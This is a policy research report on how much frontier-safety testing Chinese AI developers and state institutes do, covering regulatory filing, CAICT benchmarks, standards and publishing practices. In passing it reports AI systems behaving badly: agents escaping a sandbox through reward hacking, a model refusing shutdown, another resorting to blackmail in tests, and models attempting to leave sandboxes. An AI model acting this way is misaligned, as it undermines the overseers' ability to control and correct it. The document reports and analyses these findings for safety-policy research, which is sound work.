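*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai released the weights after the two-week evaluation with its partners. The delay shows that a risk judgement could change when Z.ai launches a model, but it does not show what result, if any, would have led the company to keep the weights private.

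### Promises and whether companies kept them

Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. The commitments centre on red lines, meaning a company is supposed to decide which dangerous capabilities would be unacceptable and what it will do if a model reaches them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had also approached other Chinese companies.

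The Chinese commitments of December 2024 share much of their language with the Seoul commitments. CAICT announced them, and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, led the effort. Signatories promised to red-team their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal safety organisations. They also accepted more extensive duties on data and infrastructure security, and a specific duty to take suitable precautions with open-source models. But Singer notes that only the Seoul text is built around red lines and the steps to take when a model crosses them. A company could therefore keep the Chinese promises without deciding what would stop it from releasing a model.

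There is little evidence that the signatories carried out either set of promises promptly. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. It also noted that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of Chinese commitments.

DeepSeek's later conduct suggests that whether a company signs safety pledges is a poor guide to what it does. DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul or join the second Chinese round, yet in December 2026 it published the kind of framework that Z.ai had promised for February 2025. Shortly before that, it had commissioned Concordia's assessment of V4-Pro. These steps are in the spirit of DeepSeek's 2024 pledge, but they came two years later, and nothing shows that the pledge caused them. Z.ai's staged release partly fits its Seoul promise, because Z.ai took a specific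 precaution in response to a dangerous capability, but it did so without a published threshold.

### Grading each trace

Reward hacking is the hardest case to classify. According to Colville, OpenAI identified it as a main reason its agents broke out of a secure sandbox and into Hugging Face, so reducing it may also reduce the risk of losing control of an agent. Concordia AI also treats reducing reward hacking as safety work, and covered DeepSeek's measures in its newsletter on AI safety in China. But a developer with no interest in severe risks would still need to stop its coding agents from cheating. Work on reward hacking therefore counts here as ordinary engineering unless the company tests for a dangerous tendency or builds containment for agents it does not trust.

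| Trace | Type of work | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 evaluation | Mostly content safety | May postdate the release |
| DeepSeek's account of its training data | Content safety | Little detail on methods |
| DeepSeek's reported frontier-risk evaluation | Possibly frontier safety | Anonymous sources, unknown scope |
| DeepSeek's sandbox controls | Engineering with a frontier-safety benefit | Built mainly to make training work |
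| Reward-hacking disclosures by Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax | Ordinary engineering | Selective reporting |
| The Qwen team's study of verifiers | Ordinary engineering | Also useful for alignment |
| Alibaba's comparison of sandbox behaviour | Frontier safety, narrow | Success of attempts not measured |
| Z.ai's fine-tuning test and internal monitoring | Frontier safety, if accurate | Self-reported |
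| Z.ai's Safety Center and emergency plans | Mainly product and content safety | Self-reported |
| GLM-5.3's staged release | Frontier safety, cyber only | No stated threshold for withholding weights |
| The Seoul and Chinese commitments | Promises, not evidence of testing | Weak follow-through |

Apart from the anonymous report about DeepSeek, every frontier-safety entry in the table dates from 2026. Chinese developers may have started this work only recently, as their models became capable enough to need it, or they may have started earlier and become more willing to talk about it. Z.ai's answers somewhat support the second possibility, because the company already claimed to do internal testing and monitoring before it made its cyber precautions public with GLM-5.3.

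## Testing done for Chinese regulators and state institutes

A company generally has to let officials try its model before it can offer a chatbot to the public in China, so the filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China is a natural place to look for safety work that outsiders don't see. CAICT and other state institutes also test models, but outside the filing system.

### The filing procedure

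A guide from the Guangzhou city government describes the procedure in six steps:

1. The company contacts the regulator's provincial office and gets a filing form.
2. It prepares the documents that the form and the assessment criteria call for.
3. It tests the model itself, writes up the results and sets up test accounts for officials.
4. It gives the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
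5. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the model does not pass, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
6. The national regulator repeats the document review and carries out a technical review. It then issues a filing number or makes the company file again.

The filing documents include a safety assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The company also has to describe its training data and how it moderates content. A service that only calls another company's filed model goes through a lighter registration that doesn't require the safety assessment report.

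Officials get two kinds of test account, one with the company's additional moderation and one without it. Testing what a model can do, rather than what its filters let through, requires the second kind. Before launch, the regulator therefore already has much of the access that a dangerous-capability evaluation would require.

Less is known about what officials do with that access. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing in 2024. The lawyers said that officials test a model and the company fine-tunes it, over repeated rounds, until the officials are satisfied. Some said that the regulator had outsourced the tests to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which. There was no official account of what the testers look for, though every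 insider expected content to be the top priority.

Scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many firms merely register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan argued that regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account, at least for public chatbots. If he is right, the state could use filing to stop a model with dangerous capabilities, although there is no evidence that it has.

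The regulator publishes the names and numbers of successful filings, but not the assessment reports, test results or failed attempts. It had listed 190 models by August 2024. A reference card from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a vendor that credits the regulator's registry, gives a total of 796 services by the end of February 2026. There are therefore probably hundreds of safety assessment reports that no outsider has read.

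### What the required tests measure

The national standard that took effect in November 2025 is the best public indication of what those reports contain. Its drafters, who included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, meant it to support filing. CSET's full translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists the 31 risks in five categories, each with a minimum number of test questions.

| Category | Risks | Minimum questions per risk |
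|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 |

All 31 risks concern the content of the training data or of the model's answers. None is a biological, chemical or cyber capability, deception, or loss of control. The question bank must include at least 850 questions on the first two categories, which is 42.5% of its minimum size.

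A developer could still include questions about bombs or pathogens under a heading such as terrorism or national security. But those questions would test whether the model gives an acceptable answer, not how much it could help an attacker.

The pass marks also suit tests of content better than tests of weapons risks. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of the listed risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer, which include questions about China's political system and history. The first test therefore allows up to 10% of answers to fail, but a model that gave an attacker useful instructions that often would be dangerous.

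The standard also includes ordinary security requirements unrelated to content. Companies must audit their code, check the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour) and watch for malicious inputs. This work is worth doing but provides little information about severe risks.

An earlier version of the standard, a technical document from February 2024, did mention frontier risks. It told developers to pay attention to whether a model could deceive people, copy or modify itself, write malware, or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it gave no tests for any of these. Bit Wise points out in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that the draft national standard of May 2024 dropped the passage and the final version did not restore it. A company can therefore complete the standard's assessment without looking at these risks. TC260 put similar risks into its voluntary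 governance framework in September 2024, so the drafters may have thought they belonged there.

Filing still takes substantial testing. Developers run the standard's tests themselves, and NetEase, which sells compliance services, told its customers that provincial offices often expect more than the written minimum. It recommended 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of 97% instead of 95%. The invisible-work hypothesis is right about content safety, because companies do a lot of testing that they send to the government but don't publish.

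Outsiders can see the effects of that testing in the models' answers. When the China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the Z.ai and DeepSeek models replied only with template statements about the government's efforts to preserve ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes and also praised the government's work.

### CAICT's voluntary evaluations

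CAICT, which belongs to China's industry ministry, could give the state results from tests that cover more than content. It has evaluated AI products since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. Elmgren and Guest think companies take part largely because a good score helps them sell their products. CAICT also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which helps it recruit participants.

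CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. The benchmark dealt mainly with content, resistance to attacks and application safety, but ChinAI's *Abandoned?* notes that it also had items labelled "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". These items suggest some interest in loss of control, but a model's statements about wanting power are poor evidence of what it would do with tools and a long task.

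New results followed every quarter. For the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that also handle other media, including one from DeepSeek. The tests used attacks such as prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads. The next update, in May 2025, covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

Version 2.0 of CAICT's benchmark, released on 10 February 2026, has a section on frontier safety. It covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Version 2.0 also adds tests for AI agents and for sectors such as energy and finance. Judging by this description, the benchmark is now closer to the evaluations that Western institutes run. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2024 benchmark already covered help with biological, chemical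 and cyber weapons, as Elmgren and Guest report.

Concordia noted that CAICT's test categories for the first half of 2026 covered only part of version 2.0, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest. CAICT's first-quarter results covered agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. For its next round, CAICT invited companies to register models for testing in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. The round included tests of the safety of coding models, the security of AI smartphones and how autonomously AI systems write code.

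No results from the June and July round seem to have circulated widely. They may still be public, since CAICT announced its first results in 2024 on the Chinese messaging platform WeChat, where people outside China can easily miss a post. Until someone finds newer results, the frontier section is evidence of what CAICT intends to measure, but not that any developer has taken the tests.

CAICT also works more directly with companies on safety. Researchers from Alibaba, CAICT and Nanjing University built *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark published in English at a major conference. But it measures whether models give accurate short answers on safety-related subjects, which is quite different from testing for severe risks.

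### The tests of 15 coding models

CAICT's most relevant published work is its July 2025 evaluation of 15 coding models. Nine were Alibaba Qwen models, four were Z.ai GLM models and two were DeepSeek models. CAICT rated one model controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk.

The tests looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. They covered three kinds of task: turning a written request into code, rewriting existing code, and explaining code in words. AI Safety in China reports the main findings:

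- People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes.
- The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks.
- When asked to rewrite code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted 53.7% of the time.

These are frontier-safety results, at least for cyber misuse. They also go beyond the filing standard, because CAICT checked both whether the models refused and whether the code they wrote worked. They do not show how much the models helped, since some testers might have found similar code online. Measuring that would require comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

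The evaluation is weaker evidence about the companies. All 15 models were open-source, so CAICT could test them without the developers' help. The results do not show that DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai had run any such test. If the companies had tested for cyber misuse, they either missed these weaknesses or released the models anyway. All three also had chatbots approved for use in China at about that time, which suggests that passing the content checks did little to prevent misuse of a company's coding models.

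ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymises most of its results, so a reader can't tell from the totals alone which company made the two high-risk models. The same report mentions an unnamed Chinese reasoning model, released in 2025, whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack. However, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group named DeepSeek's R1 when they found sensitive material in 6% of its reasoning processes, which they described as a new kind of content risk.

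CAICT probably leaves out names for commercial reasons. It depends on companies to volunteer their models, which they do partly to impress customers. If CAICT published a bad score under a company's name, that company might not come back. Certificates avoid this problem because companies can advertise good results and keep quiet about bad ones. This encourages participation, but outsiders who need to know about a particular model get only an average.

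### What Jeffrey Ding missed

One of the few documented cases of a Western specialist overlooking Chinese safety work that was already public involves the coding tests. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI for ChinAI, reviewed three Chinese safety benchmarks in mid-2025. He praised CAICT for its regular updates but concluded that their scope was shrinking, citing the update that covered only hallucination. In March 2026 he wrote that this conclusion was wrong because he had missed the detailed assessments of coding models.

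Ding may have been too hard on himself, since the coding results were quite possibly not yet available when he wrote his review. ChinAI comes out about once a week at most, and the correction came 36 issues after the review, so the review almost certainly appeared by early July 2025. CAICT released the coding results that month and did not publish them in full until November.

Ding's original conclusion was also partly right. Concordia, writing after the release of version 2.0, agreed that CAICT's published results had narrowed during 2025 compared with the 2024 framework. The results covered hallucination and coding security, but not the items on power-seeking. Ding had missed the one of the two subjects that was more important for frontier safety.

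The case still supports a modest form of the hypothesis. Ding reads Chinese, follows CAICT and had looked for this kind of work, yet he did not report the results until about eight months after their release. A Western analyst who relies on English search results would be much more likely to miss them. But the work did not stay hidden for long, as Concordia had already described it in English, and the testing Ding overlooked was done by a state institute rather than a developer.

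### The counterparts to Western safety institutes

The British and American institutes test companies' models for dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks. Foreigners looking for a Chinese equivalent usually find the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched alongside the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025.

The association does not do this testing itself. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. It includes universities, state-backed research centres and bodies under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but its exact relationship with the state is unclear. Several of the people behind it, including the computer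 scientist Andrew Yao, have warned publicly about catastrophic risks.

Some of its members do test models. Singer and colleagues name CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute. Their evaluations cover risks ranging from harm to China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the evaluations is sometimes hard to judge. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing also appears to evaluate Chinese models.

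The difficulty is that access and subject matter do not seem to coincide in any one body.

| Body | What it tests | Access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Mainly content, according to insiders | Yes, through filing |
| CAICT | Content, hallucination, agents and coding misuse, with frontier tests planned | Not needed for the 15 open-source models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Includes help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons | Little public evidence that it can demand access |
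| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Some safety evaluations | No public evidence |
| Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing | Apparently safety evaluations of Chinese models | No public evidence |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | No tests of its own | None apparent |

The regulator can examine a model before launch but seems to check mainly the content of its output. The institutes that study weapons and cyberattacks have no evident power to make a company hand over an unreleased model. A company could cooperate voluntarily, perhaps in private, but there is no published case of one of these institutes delaying a major launch because of a dangerous capability.

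TC260 could eventually connect the two. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety, led by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with a vice-chair from CAICT. At the first meeting, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they arrive. *AI Safety in China* reports that the priorities TC260 announced days later included agents, guardrails and data protection, but not tests for dangerous capabilities.

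### Results that only the state sees

The state knows a good deal about these models that the public does not. The regulator has the assessment reports, the results of its own tests and a record of which models needed several attempts. It has also been able to see how each model behaves without the company's extra moderation. CAICT presumably knows which models its anonymous scores belong to. Officials may also receive warnings from developers, since Z.ai says it would notify a regulator if a model exceeded the company's threshold for unacceptable risk.

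An outsider who counts only published results will miss all of this testing, and a safety index that gives no credit for it may understate how much a Chinese model has been tested. But the unpublished results are probably mostly about content, since the standard requires content testing and the lawyers who had taken companies through filing expected officials to care about content. CAICT did not add a dedicated frontier section to its benchmark until 2026.

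Officials may be using the unmoderated accounts to test for cyber or biological capabilities without telling anyone. The interviews date from 2024, when models were much weaker and officials had less reason to run such tests. Even if officials do run them, the company might only supply an account. The hidden file would count as a developer's frontier-safety work only if it contained the company's own tests for dangerous capabilities, and no known filing rule requires those.

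## Chinese-language reports, standards and journals

Outsiders can't read companies' filings, but Chinese institutes, companies and scholars publish a great deal about AI safety, and anyone who reads Chinese can check it for tests of dangerous capabilities. Most of this material falls into five kinds.

| Kind of document | Where it appears | Likely readers |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports by state institutes | The institute's website, above all CAICT's | Companies and officials |
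| Frameworks and guides from TC260 | TC260's website | Compliance staff and regulators |
| Company white papers | Industry conferences, company and financial websites | Customers and investors |
| Journal articles | Chinese academic journals and their online platforms | Scholars and policy advisers |
| Conference talks | Events such as those in Shanghai and Wuzhen, then the Chinese press | The industry, officials and journalists |

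### CAICT's two reports

CAICT published two long reports on AI safety within about two months, and their similar titles make them easy to confuse. In the report of 24 November 2025, CAICT set priorities for governing AI by weighing how severe each harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. CAICT rated loss of control over AGI a "medium-low priority" because it considered this harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. It rated data leaks from chatbots in some industries higher, at medium, because they are less severe but much more likely. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring of loss of control and technical preparation for it.

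This is a reasonable way for a ministry's institute to decide what to regulate first. It suits developers less well because it gives lower priority to any risk that depends on future models, however bad the outcome. A company that followed CAICT's priorities would probably start testing for loss of control late.

The November report also has little on other frontier risks. CAICT divided them into "alignment resistance" and self-awareness, and its example of self-awareness was AI agents conversing in a non-human language. That is weak evidence, since programs routinely exchange data in formats people can't read. CAICT did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks, although its president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance.

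The report contains new experiments, chiefly the tests of coding models described above. CAICT also included findings by others. ChinAI highlights one from Peking University researchers, who found that a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree could trigger endless reasoning in DeepSeek's R1. This is Chinese research on a Chinese model, but it concerns reliability rather than severe risk.

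CAICT also compared Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks and concluded that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT runs one of the main Chinese benchmarks and has no obvious reason to understate what Chinese testers do, so its conclusion is evidence against the idea that a large body of frontier testing exists in Chinese.

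The second report, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (January 2026), is about how companies should govern AI safety and does not rank risks. Its passage on dangerous behaviour by frontier models relies on other people's experiments. CAICT cites the American group Palisade Research, which found that OpenAI's o3 refused to be shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of trials. CAICT's own figures are for hallucination rates, which were above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle other media. The report also describes a set of more than 15,000 test items for coding models.

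The report's examples of good practice are more informative. CAICT cites Alibaba as an example of a company that sets rules for personal data, content, model security and intellectual property. Its example for deciding how much frontier risk to accept is OpenAI, and its examples for testing deception are Anthropic, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, OpenAI and LASR Labs. It gives no example of a Chinese developer doing either.

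CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their help with the report. It was an obvious place for them to describe any tests for deception or dangerous capabilities that they were willing to discuss in Chinese. They may have kept such tests confidential, but that would support the hypothesis that the work is internal, not the hypothesis that Western observers miss it because it is published in Chinese.

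### The national framework and the report on agents

TC260 updates the national AI Safety Governance Framework every year. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the Cyberspace Administration of China uses these updates to keep its influence over AI governance without issuing new binding rules.

The framework has come to focus more on severe risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Version 3.0, from September 2026, adds the warnings described earlier about models that improve themselves or deceive their evaluators.

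Each version of the framework sets out risks and ways to reduce them, but none reports experiments. Sheehan and Singer read version 2.0 as showing how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, which seems right. Given the framework, Chinese developers can hardly claim not to know about these risks. But it is voluntary, so a company can endorse it without testing anything.

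TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* has been largely accessible to English readers. TC260 supplied the English text of Version 1.0 (2024), and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* had published an English brief on version 3.0 by 23 September 2026.

TC260's more practical documents are easier to miss. Its largest recent one on agents is a 90-page report from spring 2026. Cybersecurity authorities had just issued a series of warnings about OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent, and TC260 wanted a more systematic approach. The report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 security threats and measures against them. Most of the threats are everyday operational problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use, and failures that spread between parts of a system.

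Two of TC260's proposed measures are closer to frontier safety: limits on what an agent may do by itself, and mechanisms that let people intervene in a running system. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) takes these as a sign of some concern about loss of human control. TC260 also proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years, including one on security testing for agents. The newsletter mentions no new experiments in the report. The report matters mainly because a testing standard could give developers a reason to run and record tests that they now treat as optional.

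Other TC260 documents contain less on frontier risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China found that China's first national standards on AI security focused on current harms. It also reports that TC260's September 2025 emergency response guide sorts and grades AI incidents without explicitly addressing frontier risks.

Developers know these documents well because they help write them. The drafters of TC260's draft guide to AI application security (January 2026) include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. An English-language search would probably miss this kind of safety work, though companies don't learn what their own models can do by helping to write a guide.

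### What companies publish in Chinese

A CAICT website linked to the AI Safety Commitments is the most promising place to look for company work that an outsider would miss by checking only English model cards. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed the commitments, and 18 had disclosed 43 safety practices in July 2025. These practices cover risk management, model security, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier-safety research. CAICT's January report mentions descriptions of safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans.

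However, the 18 companies disclosed only 43 practices, or about 2.4 each, so if each practice belongs to one area, the average company covered fewer than half of the six areas. CAICT also describes the disclosures as practices, not results. It presents testing as a future way to ensure that the disclosures are true and the measures work, so for now they are best treated as unverified claims. They could still show which companies claim to do frontier-safety research.

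Company white papers are less useful because they often advertise products. The security company 360 launched one in November 2025 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where its president, Hu Zhenquan, presented an external tool for guarding other companies' models and the protections built into 360's own knowledge-base and agent software for companies. According to 环球网's *乌镇峰会* (2025), Hu also claimed that companies that build large models lack enough practical experience of attack and defence. If he was right, they are less likely to be testing for cyber risks out of public view, but he was selling a service to fill that gap.

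Twelve organisations wrote China Unicom's *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）*, a white paper on AI safety governance. They include Huawei, 360, a carmaker's research institute and several universities. Baidu is the only one of the twelve in SemiAnalysis's count of model developers. A company is unlikely to use a paper it shares with eleven other organisations to report what its latest model can do.

Tencent's research institute has published a report on the security and ethics of large models. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the Tencent report highlights ten critical vulnerabilities in language models listed by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, an international group. The slide version of CAICT's governance report cites the same list. That part of Tencent's report therefore relays foreign work to Chinese readers and does not describe tests of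 Tencent's models.

### Journal articles on frontier risks

Chinese journals publish serious work on catastrophic risks, but most of it is about law, international relations or ethics. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, 2025) argues against governing AI by analogy with nuclear weapons, on the grounds that the technologies differ too much and that a Cold War frame leaves out countries other than the United States and China. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, calls for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundancy to prevent an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl accident.

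Two other essays are quite specific about severe risks. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warns that someone could fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards and then get its help with dangerous biological materials. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to have legal authority to suspend the development of extremely risky AI. Neither essay includes a test of a model, judging by the summaries in AI Safety in China.

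The engineering journals come closer to testing. Jia Kun and colleagues (2026) combined AI analysis with expert judgement to classify real safety cases, then graded the risks as high, medium or low. Their method covers known problems but does not show what a new model could do.

Yang Weiping (杨伟平) and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 170,000 test items for a paper accepted by the Chinese journal *Scientia Sinica Informationis*. They added jailbreak attacks and tested 19 open and closed models. The models' safety varied considerably from one kind of risk to another. The work is substantial and easy for a Western reader to miss, but it deals mainly with content safety, such as ideological bias, hate speech and misleading information.

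None of these six articles reports a developer's tests of its own models for dangerous capabilities. Six is a small sample of a large literature, so there may be exceptions. In a 2025 glossary, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese literature. This is another reason to doubt that there are many exceptions, because researchers who regularly published measurements of loss of control in Chinese would have needed a definition.

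### Why test results usually appear in English

Machine-learning researchers in China have strong reasons to publish in English. The field's leading conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, use English, and researchers need papers there to get citations, jobs and promotions. A company that releases open weights also wants foreign programmers to use its model, and they need documentation they can read.

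Chinese institutions commonly publish technical work in English. CAICT's January report, written in Chinese for Chinese companies, cites papers from Tsinghua University and the Harbin Institute of Technology by their English titles. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published its assessment of frontier risks, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), in English. The engineering papers on reward hacking from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Alibaba's Qwen team also have English titles.

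A developer that measured something new about deception or cyberattacks and wanted credit for it would therefore probably publish in English. If it wanted to keep the result secret, it would have little reason to publish in Chinese either, since its main domestic competitors could read the paper.

This reasoning is weaker for people who don't need academic credit. State testers write for officials and Chinese companies, which is why CAICT's coding results came out in Chinese. A company's policy staff may also write for a domestic audience first. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, for example, has a Chinese title. So safety plans and state test results can go unread abroad for a while, though most technical research does not.

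### Who reads and translates whom

Chinese readers follow Western debates about AI safety closely. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) collects 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays about superintelligent AI. Duff estimates that "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, each probably had more than a million Chinese readers. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, discussions of Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views.

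The coverage was mostly sympathetic or neutral. It brought the warnings about losing control of AI to Chinese readers but often left out politics. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. One financial news provider translated almost all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made these cuts without instructions from the state.

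Duff chose four prominent essays, so his figures don't show whether engineers at Moonshot or ByteDance read technical papers on evaluation. CAICT's January report is better evidence of what specialists read. Thirty-six of its 41 footnotes lead to English-language pages or papers. Two of the links contain the tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, so the authors apparently used ChatGPT to find some of their sources.

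Official translation also helps. The British government published a Chinese summary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), by two researchers at Fudan University, summarised the next edition in February 2026, the month it appeared.

Much less is translated or summarised from Chinese into English, and a few people do most of it. Concordia summarises new documents, and CSET translates selected ones, including a government guide to AI industry standards. When Jeffrey Ding translated the first half of CAICT's governance slides for ChinAI, he asked readers for help with the full report. His translation of the November report came out in March 2026, about four months after the original. Nobody seems to have counted Chinese safety documents and their translations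 as Duff counted articles, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Chinese institutions also translate some of their own work into English. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) has Chinese and English editions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which has contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax, is also available in English. For risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends dangerous-capability evaluations before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. But its analysis draws on public information and expert input, and contributing to the report doesn't commit the contributors' employers to following its advice.

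This choice of what to translate may lead people who read only the English documents to overestimate how much attention Chinese companies pay to frontier safety, whereas the hypothesis predicts that they underestimate it. The documents that Chinese institutions translate into English often discuss catastrophic risks and international cooperation. CAICT's January report, written for Chinese companies, devotes far more space to hallucination, watermarks, data quality and the needs of banks and hospitals.

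### How much the language barrier hides

Western readers miss a good deal of policy thinking, standards work and content testing because it is written up in Chinese. Analysts who describe China as uninterested in catastrophic risks have probably not read enough of this material.

The Chinese-language sources, though, mostly do not show developers doing frontier-safety work of their own that Western observers have missed. The institute reports, standards documents, white papers and journal articles contain no dangerous-capability evaluation by a developer. The case for such unseen work would be stronger if the 43 practices on CAICT's disclosure website turned out to include test results for particular models.

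## Safety research published with universities and state laboratories

Some company safety research goes unnoticed even though it is in English, because a university or an institute is listed first on the paper. State-backed laboratories, meanwhile, do much of the Chinese testing for frontier risks, and readers who see Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi in the results may wrongly credit those companies with the tests.

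### How company work comes to carry a university's name

Internships are one common source of these joint papers. A doctoral student who spends a year at a company usually still lists the university as an affiliation, and the company may appear second or only in a footnote about the internship. The student's supervisor often signs as corresponding author, the contact for questions, which makes the paper look even more like university research.

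Joint laboratories are harder to interpret. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train a model to be safe without making it worse at other tasks. Three of its six authors list the Tsinghua-Bosch Joint ML Center among several affiliations, but all six use Tsinghua email addresses, and the lead author works in the School of Life Sciences. A search for Bosch in every affiliation would find the paper but not show that anyone from Bosch had worked on it. Bosch is a German engineering group, not an AI developer, but a Chinese developer's joint laboratory would look much the same on a paper.

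Professors who found or advise companies can publish under the university's name or the company's, and people with posts at two institutions can have the same work listed under both. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and his Tsinghua web page lists the laboratory's first frontier-risk report, from 2025, among his papers. Anyone who adds up the two institutions' publications will count that report twice.

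Grants are the hardest form of company involvement to detect. A company that funds a professor's project may be named only in the paper's acknowledgements, so counting affiliations would miss it.

### Z.ai and Tsinghua

Z.ai has closer university ties than most developers. It grew out of Tsinghua's computer-science department, and the university still held 3.5% of the listed company in August 2026, according to WireScreen (2026), which tracks the ownership of Chinese companies. Z.ai's chief scientist, Tang Jie, is a Tsinghua professor. When someone with posts at both publishes a safety paper, it might be company research, academic research or both, and the affiliation line lists only what the authors chose to declare.

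Crediting Z.ai with Tsinghua's safety research in general would still be a mistake. A 3.5% stake doesn't make the university part of the company, and Tsinghua has many other partners. A paper counts as evidence about Z.ai only if Z.ai's staff, money or unreleased models went into it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out how developers should handle the risks of releasing powerful models for download. Five of the eight named contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Z.ai. Z.ai employees therefore contributed to real safety work, though counting papers by lead author would attribute all of it to Concordia.

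### Alibaba's visible and less visible papers

Alibaba publishes some safety research under its own name, including the Qwen team's study of verifiers and a comparison of how often models try to leave a sandbox. It also worked with CAICT and Nanjing University on Chinese SafetyQA, a benchmark that tests whether models answer questions on safety subjects accurately.

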